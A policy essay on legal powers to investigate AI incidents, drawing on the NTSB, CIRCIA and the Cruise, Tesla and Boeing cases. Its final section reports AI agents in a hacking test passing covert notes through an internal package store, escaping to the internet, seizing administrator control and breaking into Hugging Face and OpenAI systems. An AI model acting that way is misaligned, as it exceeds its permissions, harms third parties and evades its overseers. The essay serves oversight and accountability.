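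The US government tried ambitious log-retention rules for its own computer systems after the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders reached government networks through widely used software. Several agencies had lacked the logs they needed to investigate it. In 2021 the White House budget office told agencies to keep priority logs in active storage for 12 months and in cheaper "cold" storage for another 18, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. In May 2026 it cut the requirement to six months of searchable logs and 12 months of retrievable ones. The office wrote that keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies", as quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026).

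Six months would have covered the delays in Philadelphia and Australia. Even 12 months might have been too short for the US visa forms, since most of them went undiscovered for over a year, according to one published set of dates.

Analysing AI transcripts may cost more than storing them. The transcripts METR examined at OpenAI contained about as much text as 10,000 novels, which would fit on an ordinary phone, but analysing them took $400,000 worth of AI use, according to Semafor. Storage costs more when a company has hundreds of millions of transcripts, or when it also keeps saved models and test environments. Even then, the company could keep the original records in cheap storage and pay for a detailed search only when it had a reason to.

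The privacy objection is also much weaker for a developer's own tests, which need not contain customer data. Many of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 happened during training or testing. A developer could keep transcripts from training and testing for years and still delete its customers' conversations after 30 days.

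## What official investigators can demand, and the limits on them

Even when a company has kept the evidence, outsiders can see it only if the company lets them or the law gives them a right to it. Johnson (2026) points out in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that AI developers controlled the scope, terms and time frame of the work when they gave groups such as METR access. After transport accidents, US investigators set those terms themselves.

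The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft accidents and many accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and ships. Its powers come from title 49 of the U.S. Code, and its working rules are in title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022). The NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017) reorganised those rules to cover every kind of transport. The NTSB has no general authority over AI, but each of its powers has a rough equivalent for AI.

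| Power | Legal basis | What it might cover after an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Make operators report accidents and preserve evidence | Code of Federal Regulations, part 830 | Transcripts, the model version, staff messages |
| Enter, inspect and control testing | U.S. Code, section 1134 | The test environment, reruns of the model |
| Summon witnesses and evidence | U.S. Code, section 1113 | Engineers, training records |
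| Direct the companies that take part | Code of Federal Regulations, part 831 | The developer's experts and internal review |
| Publish findings | U.S. Code, section 1131 | The cause of the failure |

### From the accident to the report

An airline must notify the nearest NTSB office immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a landing on a taxiway, even if nobody was hurt. These rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, also require the airline to preserve the wreckage, the recorders, and its own documents and memoranda about the event. Before the NTSB takes custody, people may move wreckage only to rescue someone, protect the public, or prevent further damage. If possible, they must first sketch or photograph how it lay.

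An AI developer would face a similar conflict between limiting the damage and keeping the evidence. It might have to stop an agent and cancel its passwords within minutes, but it could save a copy of the machine before repairing it.

NTSB investigators may enter the site after showing their credentials and written notice of their authority. They can copy records and remove wreckage. Their inquiry normally has priority over those of other federal agencies, so they get the first look at the evidence and the first interviews. Under the U.S. Code, only the NTSB decides how to test the evidence, who does the testing and who watches. One reason is that a test can destroy a damaged part. Another is that a company might choose a test it expected to pass. This second problem would be the bigger worry with AI, because the result of rerunning a model depends heavily on the prompt and settings.

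In May 2024 Congress gave the NTSB an explicit right to obtain design data, so it could run its own physics-based simulations of an accident. The right extends to a manufacturer's suppliers and parent companies, and it covers any information the NTSB needs to read a recording. For AI, the closest equivalent would be access to the model and its scaffolding, which METR has said outside investigators need.

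If someone refuses to cooperate, the NTSB can issue a subpoena for testimony or evidence, including personal phones and medical records. It can't punish a refusal itself, so it has to ask a federal district court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can treat disobedience of its order as contempt. Most of the pressure to cooperate comes from the court. In 2022 the NTSB's maximum civil penalty for failing to report an accident or preserve the wreckage was $1,850, which is too small to matter much to a large airline.

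Investigators may question anyone who knows something relevant. A witness can bring one representative, who may be a lawyer but may not add to the witness's testimony or advocate for the witness's employer. Investigators can remove a representative who breaks these rules. An engineer can therefore have legal advice without the company's lawyer answering for them.

The NTSB also needs help from the companies it is investigating, because few people understand a jet engine as well as its designers. The investigator in charge can admit companies and other organisations as "parties" if their staff or products were involved and they can supply technical experts. Only the FAA has a right to take part. A party's representatives may not hold legal positions or represent insurers or people claiming compensation.

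Parties must follow the NTSB's instructions and can lose their status if they withhold information. If a party reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the NTSB its findings. It may use what it learns to fix a safety problem, but it needs permission to publish anything before the NTSB does. METR's arrangement with OpenAI was nearly the opposite.

Parties still have a motive to steer investigators away from their own products. After an air crash, they can check one another, because the engine maker has reason to point out the airline's maintenance errors and the airline has reason to point out defects in the engine. When an AI agent fails in a developer's own test, there may be no one outside the company who knows enough to contradict its experts. Investigators of AI incidents would therefore need more expertise of their own or have to bring in specialists from rival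 companies, who would also have conflicts of interest.

Parties to an investigation may propose findings, but the NTSB alone decides the probable cause. It must publish its report free online. Under the U.S. Code, if a report takes more than two years, the NTSB must explain the delay to Congress and report its progress every 90 days. Most AI developers would have replaced the model involved within two years, so an AI investigator would need to publish basic facts much earlier, as the NTSB usually does in a preliminary report about a month after a crash.

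The NTSB can make recommendations after an accident, but it cannot order repairs or punish anyone for causing it. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer each recommendation addressed to the department and must give reasons for any refusal. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the answer, so if a similar accident happens later, the public can see who rejected the advice and why.

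### Separating safety from blame

NTSB investigators do not determine anyone's liability. The Code of Federal Regulations calls their inquiries "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties", and Section 1154 of the U.S. Code bars any part of an NTSB report from evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Without that rule, a sentence about the probable cause could be worth millions of dollars to one side, and companies would have more reason to fight over its wording than to help explain the accident.

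The rule gives companies limited protection. It keeps the report containing the NTSB's conclusions out of court, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) distinguishes that report from the investigator's factual report, which litigants may use. If the same rule covered AI, the victim of a break-in could show a court the investigator's timeline of the agent's commands, but not the board's opinion that poor isolation had caused the break-in. The victim could still hire an expert to argue from the timeline that poor isolation was the cause.

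Cockpit recordings have stronger protection, so that pilots need not worry that the public will hear their private conversations or last words. The NTSB may not release the audio. A litigant can obtain it only if a judge examines it in private and decides that a fair trial requires it, and may use it only in that case. Lawmakers could protect customers' conversations with AI systems in much the same way.

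The separation from criminal law is weaker. Other federal agencies can investigate the same accident, and the NTSB exchanges information with them. If the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds signs of an intentional crime, the FBI takes priority, although the NTSB may continue its own inquiry. Unlike most air crashes, a break-in by an AI agent usually looks like a crime, at least until someone establishes that nobody told the agent to do it. An AI board with the same rule might often have to wait behind the FBI for evidence of whether anyone did.

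### Constitutional and evidentiary limits

US courts give agencies broad access to companies' records. They are more protective of private premises and of what people might say against themselves.

The basic test for whether an agency can demand records comes from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report on how they were obeying an earlier order, and the Supreme Court upheld the demand. The Court said such a demand is lawful if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency may ask just to make sure a company is obeying the law, even without evidence of wrongdoing.

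An AI investigator with suitable authority could probably demand every transcript in which an agent contacted Hugging Face's servers during a given month. A company could more easily challenge a demand for "all records about safety" as too vague. Courts can also narrow demands that would seriously disrupt a business, so instead of requiring a company to hand over hundreds of millions of transcripts, a court might require it to search them.

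Entering a building is different because it can require a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal workplace inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. But it made inspection warrants easier to get than criminal ones. An inspector can get one by showing that a neutral inspection plan selected the business, even without suspecting that business in particular.

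In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law under which hotel owners could go to jail for refusing to show police their guest registers on the spot. It did so because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply. The Court also said that police who suspected tampering could guard a register until the hearing. A temporary order against deletion could serve the same purpose for computer logs.

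The Court allows warrantless inspections in some closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it said it had recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and scrapping cars. An AI company could argue that it belongs to none of them. Investigators might address this argument by following the NTSB's procedure. If someone disobeys an inspection notice, the NTSB can go to court, where a judge hears that person's objections before punishing anyone.

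AI companies also hold other people's information. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conducted a search when they compelled Google to hand over the locations of phones near a crime scene, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. People tell AI systems things at least as private as their location, so investigators who want customers' conversations may face similar arguments. Transcripts of a developer's own tests should raise fewer problems.

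The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves, but companies have no such right. OpenAI could not refuse to produce its transcripts because they might incriminate the company. An engineer who had switched off a safeguard could refuse to answer questions if the answers might lead to prosecution. The government can then compel the testimony by granting immunity, which stops prosecutors from using the answers, or anything derived from them, against the engineer. A safety investigator might want to grant immunity when a prosecutor would not, but a federal agency needs the attorney general's approval to do so.

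Lawyer–client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice, including what employees tell its lawyers in an internal inquiry. But in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege does not cover the underlying facts. If an engineer told the company's lawyer that the test machines were connected to the internet, investigators might not get the lawyer's notes, but they could ask the engineer whether the machines were connected. A company also can't make an existing transcript privileged by sending it to a lawyer.

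The NTSB can sometimes obtain more information by making cooperation a condition of party status. A party has to submit the findings of its internal review even if they contain privileged material, which it must label. The NTSB then checks whether the material is relevant and whether publishing it is necessary.

Trade secrets mainly limit what investigators can publish. A company marks the confidential pages, and the NTSB must give it at least 10 days' notice and a chance to comment before disclosing anything from them. The NTSB can still publish the information when it needs it to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause. An investigator of AI incidents could work the same way, and would seldom need to publish a model's weights to explain what the model did. It would need excellent security, though, because a thief who copied the weights could cause harm that penalties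 could not undo.

Evidence abroad is harder to obtain. The NTSB can summon witnesses and evidence to a hearing from anywhere in the United States, but not from other countries. American courts often make companies produce records under their control, even if the records are stored on foreign servers, but a judge may have to weigh the demand against another country's privacy or secrecy laws.

Aviation deals with this partly by treaty. Under an annex to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the country where an accident happened is responsible for the investigation. The NTSB joins the inquiry if the aircraft or its operator was American. AI has no equivalent treaty. If it had one, Australia would have led an inquiry into the breach of its Medicare portal, and American officials could have joined and collected evidence from OpenAI in the United States.

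### Two weaker designs for cyber incidents

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, after the SolarWinds hack, to investigate cyberattacks. Its members were government officials and private-sector experts. It had no subpoena power, so companies could decline to answer its questions.

The board could still do useful work when a company cooperated. In 2023, hackers linked to China got into US officials' email accounts on Microsoft's systems. In its April 2024 report, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had also published a post with a theory of how the hackers obtained a crucial digital key. It admitted to the board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft's size and its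 many government customers gave it strong reasons to cooperate, and a smaller company with more damaging facts to disclose might have refused.

The board no longer exists in that form. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US phone and broadband networks. Toby Murray, a cybersecurity professor, called the dismissal risky in *Trump has fired a major cyber security investigations body*. Puri's advocacy newsletter *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (2026) still described the board as disbanded in November 2026. That month, two members of Congress proposed a new board with no enforcement authority, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

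An executive order had created the board, so the administration could end its work without asking Congress. Abolishing the NTSB would take a new law, but its members are less secure. President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, relies on mandatory reports and keeps the subpoena in reserve. Companies in critical sectors such as energy and water will have to report substantial cyber incidents to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. If CISA has reason to believe that a company has failed to report, the process has three steps:

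1. CISA asks the company for information.
2. If it has no adequate answer after 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena.
3. If the company ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the matter to the attorney general, who can sue to enforce it.

The law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to recommend reporting early. If the company reports as required, litigants can't use the report as evidence, and regulators generally can't base enforcement on information they obtained only from it. A company that waits for a subpoena loses much of this protection, because CISA can pass its answers to regulators or prosecutors.

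Companies do not have to report under the law until a final rule from CISA takes effect. The agency published a draft in April 2024, then missed the October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026.

CIRCIA would also leave a large gap for AI because it places the duty to report on the organisation that suffered the incident. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the power company would have to report what it knew, but CIRCIA would not oblige the developer to explain why its agent had done it. CISA could likewise subpoena only companies it believed had suffered an incident.

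### Does compulsion make people less candid?

The main objection to legal powers is that they may discourage people from talking freely. An engineer who expects investigators to read the team's messages may raise a concern by phone instead of in writing. Company lawyers may edit everything useful out of an incident report, and managers may stop inviting outside researchers.

The survey of physicians and the research on firms' cybersecurity records offer some support for this. The law firm Wiley Rein makes a similar case in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), which says that companies have shared more information about cyber threats over the past decade, often relying on a 2015 law that protects them when they do. But Wiley Rein advises such companies, and other things changed during that decade, including the number of attacks. All this evidence concerns lawsuits and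 penalties more than safety investigators, so it does not show how much an NTSB-style subpoena would reduce candour.

Congress addressed the objection in the NTSB's statute. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* bars the NTSB from disclosing voluntarily provided safety information if disclosure would discourage people from providing more. The protection does not apply to information related to an accident investigation. An airline can therefore share data about routine hazards with some confidence that it won't be disclosed, but it can't keep evidence about a crash confidential by volunteering it first.

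The best reply to the objection is that American aviation has had both compulsory investigation and confidential reporting for half a century. The NTSB already had its subpoena power when NASA's confidential reporting system began, and people have filed reports with NASA in large numbers ever since. The subpoena power clearly did not stop them from reporting. Pilots might have reported even more without it, but there is no way to observe that.

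Aviation also keeps voluntary reporting separate from compulsory investigation. By contrast, Senator Ed Markey's proposed AI and cybersecurity board would have both subpoena power and a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Engineers would have to trust that reporting a near miss would not lead the same board to issue a subpoena. That trust would be easier to earn if a separate body received the reports.

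The objection is also stronger for staff messages and interviews than for an agent's transcripts. Messages and interviews depend much more on people's willingness to speak plainly, whereas a transcript records what the agent did, and the engineers don't choose its wording. A sensible law could give investigators firm rights to transcripts, settings and models, and give employees more protection for what they say in interviews. Companies might respond by deleting transcripts sooner, so the law would also need to require them to preserve these records.

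### What legal powers cannot supply

The NTSB almost always knows when an aircraft has crashed, but an AI investigator often would not know that there was anything to investigate. For example, officials could not have sent OpenAI a targeted subpoena about the attack on RubyGems until outside researchers traced it to OpenAI's agents.

After publishing a notice, the NTSB can open a general inquiry into transport safety and order transport companies to answer written questions, without waiting for an accident. Congress could give an AI board a similar power to order every large developer to carry out the same search of its transcripts and report the results. Under *Morton Salt*, the board would not need to suspect any of them of wrongdoing first. The public could then compare the developers' results.

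Investigators also need staff who can understand the evidence, whatever their legal powers. CISA would house the board that members of Congress proposed in November. It lost about a third of its workforce after Trump returned to office, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. It has since added more than 200 people to critical roles and expects to add over 400 more, but about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for security clearance in September. An AI investigator would have to compete with AI companies for staff and pay for computing power, which was a large expense even in METR's short inquiry at OpenAI.

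A subpoena also cannot recover a record that nobody kept. The NTSB's preservation rules work because aircraft already carry recorders before an accident, but even those recorders have lost evidence that investigators needed. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound and recorded over the emergency before anyone saved it. Four months later, Congress passed a law requiring recorders that keep 25 hours.

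## Cases where compelled evidence changed the account

Regulators, prosecutors and victims' lawyers have used legal powers to check a company's first account of a harm. The best-known examples involve self-driving cars, an airliner's flight-control software and chatbots.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the taxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

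The most detailed account of what Cruise knew comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company hired. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator. An engineer described the dragging in the company's emergency chat channel at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise met officials later that day. Even so, each audience at first got an incomplete or disputed account.

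| Audience | First account | Full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator | A video call on 3 October in which the footage stopped before the dragging | 3 October, within three hours of an emailed request |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A meeting on 3 October, with a dispute over what the video showed | 13 October, after a written request |
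| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call on 3 October that mentioned only an immediate stop | 19 October, in reply to a formal data request |
| Journalists | A video that ended before the taxi hit her | Cruise did not show it to them |

The DMV said that the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the taxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended and could remember the video said Cruise had played all 45 seconds, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the presenter's computer could not establish which account was right. Quinn Emanuel, which had not interviewed any of the officials, thought Cruise had probably played the full video but a poor internet connection had probably obscured the dragging. Both sides agree that nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging in that meeting.

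Cruise said its staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. Its leaders were also preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the taxi for the first collision. Quinn Emanuel criticised their judgement and their "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead. Interviewees also told the firm that a colleague had been relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

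The written reports caused Cruise more legal trouble than the meetings. A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes within a day and describe what happened before, during and after them. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October, then filed a report at 2:37 p.m. that left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the report said he had not known about the dragging. The ten-day update left it out too, and Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account. NHTSA already had the evidence when it received the misleading report, but it could penalise the omission because the law required a full description.

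The DMV had a faster remedy. It could suspend Cruise's driverless permits without a court order, because Cruise needed its permission to operate. It did so on 24 October, partly because of the omission, and the company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Newsday. American AI developers need no such permit to train or test a model, so officials could not have responded to the break-ins of 2026 in the same way.

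The other penalties took longer. The California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain itself, alleging that the company had withheld a full account for 15 days (*Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling*, 2023). When Cruise offered to pay $75,000, a commission judge told it to justify that figure and to file its internal investigation report. Cruise eventually paid $112,500, or $7,500 a day, which Claims Journal (2024) reports was the most the commission could impose.

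Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which took effect in September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million and agreed to report regularly on its operations. The company had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Those four reports might have stayed incomplete if the San Francisco case had not drawn attention to Cruise's reporting.

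That November, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The admission went further than Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier. A company may accept a negotiated charge to avoid a trial, so the admission is weaker evidence of intent than a jury's verdict would be. But prosecutors had also obtained privileged documents and witness interviews. The public would have had a more favourable picture of Cruise if the inquiry had ended with the company's own review.

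### Tesla and the crash data

Private citizens can also compel a company to produce evidence by suing it. During discovery, a stage of the lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents, data and testimony from the other, and a judge can enforce the demands. Victims can do this without persuading an official to investigate, but they need a valid legal claim, a lawyer and often several years.

*Benavides v. Tesla* took more than four years to reach a verdict. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

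In 2023, their lawyers asked Tesla for the "snapshot", a package of camera and vehicle data that a Tesla normally sends to the company after a crash. Tesla produced some video and log data but said it could not find the snapshot, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla had searched its servers using the identification numbers of the car's computer and of the trip, and had concluded that the car never sent the package.

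In August 2024 the lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes how a hacker working for the plaintiffs examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. Within minutes he found the missing data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. The judge, Beth Bloom, wrote that Tesla had possessed the data "all along".

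Tesla called this a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Its lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" and would never have hidden data that helped its case. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had hidden the snapshot deliberately, and an Autopilot engineer testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database. Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

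The plaintiffs had asked for much more. If a company disobeys a discovery order, a federal judge can treat disputed facts as proved or even decide the whole case against it, but simple negligence does not justify deciding the whole case. A company that searches its records badly may face only a modest penalty unless someone can prove that its staff were more than negligent.

The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Tesla argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him. At 62 mph the car would cover 170 feet in less than two seconds, so a warning at that point would have come very late. But according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), the plaintiffs'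 expert also found that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, yet Autopilot had stayed on.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Nobody can tell how much the missing data affected the verdict. Tesla (2025) argued afterwards that evidence about the missing data had unfairly prejudiced the jury, but Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

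Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company, listed the case as pending in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also backed the appeal.

In a separate Florida lawsuit, a judge did find that Tesla had deliberately disregarded discovery orders from September and November 2023. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the company handed over 123,000 pages in July 2025. A court order can thus produce a great deal of evidence but leave the victims waiting almost two years for it.

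### The police inquiry that missed the data

The Florida Highway Patrol had investigated the Key Largo crash long before the lawsuit and had the car's computers, but it did not get the snapshot. Corporal David Riso, who led the inquiry, testified that when he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena, the lawyer said a letter would do and told him what to put in it. According to Electrek, Tesla sent call logs and a copy of the owner's manual, but not the data from the Autopilot computer.

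In June 2019 Riso took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied what he could and said the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it. Switching the computer on could start automatic processes that might overwrite the snapshot.

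Electrek, which is highly critical of Tesla, calls all this deception. Whatever Tesla intended, Riso depended on the company he was investigating to tell him which data existed, how to ask for it and whether it was readable. The NTSB, whose investigators are more specialised, had the same difficulty in 2018, when it relied on Uber for data about a self-driving Uber car that had killed a pedestrian in Arizona, according to Fortune (2018). An official who asks an AI company for "the transcript" could similarly receive a list of the agent's actions and never learn that the company had also stored the agent's reasoning.

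### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds. Two of the company's technical pilots learned of the extension in 2016 but did not tell the FAA group that decided what training airline pilots needed. The group left MCAS out of its training report, and the pilots' manuals did not mention it either.

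On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the MCAS software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing told airlines about the software roughly two weeks later. By the end of November, Indonesian investigators had published flight-recorder data showing that the aircraft had repeatedly pushed its own nose down.

The recorder showed what the software had done, but not what Boeing's staff had known. In February 2019 Boeing gave the Justice Department messages from 2016 in which its chief technical pilot wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyer said the messages referred to a malfunctioning simulator. Prosecutors had the messages for weeks before a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia on 10 March, killing 157 people. The FAA and Congress did not receive them until October. Nobody can say whether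 the FAA would have grounded the aircraft if it had seen them before the crash.

In December 2018, the FAA's own staff estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the public learned of the estimate only when a House committee released it a year later.

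That committee collected about 600,000 pages of records, mainly through written requests backed by its power to issue subpoenas. Its September 2020 report revealed that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

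In January 2021 Boeing admitted that its two technical pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. The acquittal is consistent with Boeing's admission, because the company was settling its own case and the jury had to decide whether prosecutors had proved the pilot's guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

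### Chat logs and company records

Families who sue chatbot companies often have some of the evidence before discovery begins. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI using ChatGPT conversations they had found on his phone. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that the parents had quoted selectively, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards.

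The logs alone cannot show whether anyone at OpenAI saw the warnings, so the family would also need the company's internal records.

Sometimes only the AI company has a user's full conversations with its chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. He had posted videos of some of his conversations with ChatGPT. Adams' estate alleged in a lawsuit that the chatbot had reinforced his delusions about her and that OpenAI had refused to provide the complete logs.

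State attorneys general can obtain internal records too. In January 2026, court filings by New Mexico's attorney general disclosed messages in which Meta's safety staff objected to letting minors use romantic chatbots. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. The messages are good evidence that employees raised concerns, but they do not establish that a chatbot harmed any particular child.

Courts can also stop companies from deleting logs. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. The requirement to keep saving new conversations ended that September.

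Many such cases never reach a verdict. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, sued the company in 2024. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed, but the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury weighed the evidence.

### Why famous cases can mislead

People remember these cases largely because someone obtained revealing evidence, so the cases make compulsion look more reliable than it is. Crash lawsuits against Tesla often end in dismissal or settlement, according to Fortune (2025). When Thadani and Siddiqui wrote about the Key Largo verdict, Tesla had won two such cases and settled at least four. Benavides Leon's sister and Angulo said they had turned down a confidential settlement. If they had accepted it, the public might never have learned about the snapshot.

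They were also lucky that the police had kept the car's computers and that a hacker could read them. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

California regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation of Cruise, according to SFist (2024), so even in this case much of what the public knows about the company's decisions comes from lawyers whom Cruise and GM hired.

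The selection also makes companies' first accounts look less reliable than they are, because cases in which compelled records confirm what a company said seldom make the news. These four notorious examples therefore cannot show how often first accounts are wrong.

A regulator would get a better estimate by choosing incident reports at random and demanding the underlying records for each, whether or not anyone suspected a problem. If it checked 60 reports and found no serious omissions, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one report in 20 had any, provided its staff could recognise such omissions. The checks would still miss incidents that companies never reported.

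## A voluntary investigation: the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of 2026

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR published the findings of three outside researchers whom OpenAI had let into its offices. Officials did not have to force OpenAI to explain the breach. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail or admit the researchers, whatever else the law required it to report. The case is a good test of how much a voluntary investigation can establish when a company cooperates.

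### Two months of warning signs

The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from a package store inside OpenAI, and they used it to reach the internet. In *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company traces the trouble to the spring, when agents in earlier training runs began leaving notes for one another in the store.

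| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI describes no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | At about this time, a team noticed the messages and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Looked into an alert and let the test continue |
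| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and found Hugging Face users' credentials | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Broke into OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert and connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach |

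The people who saw the warnings do not seem to have passed them on. By late June, responders had linked the alert to ExploitGym and seen that agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Agents often cheat in training, so a few notes in a package store may not have looked alarming. The company concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It does not explain who knew what in May and June, or why the warnings went no further.

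The agents then ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines.

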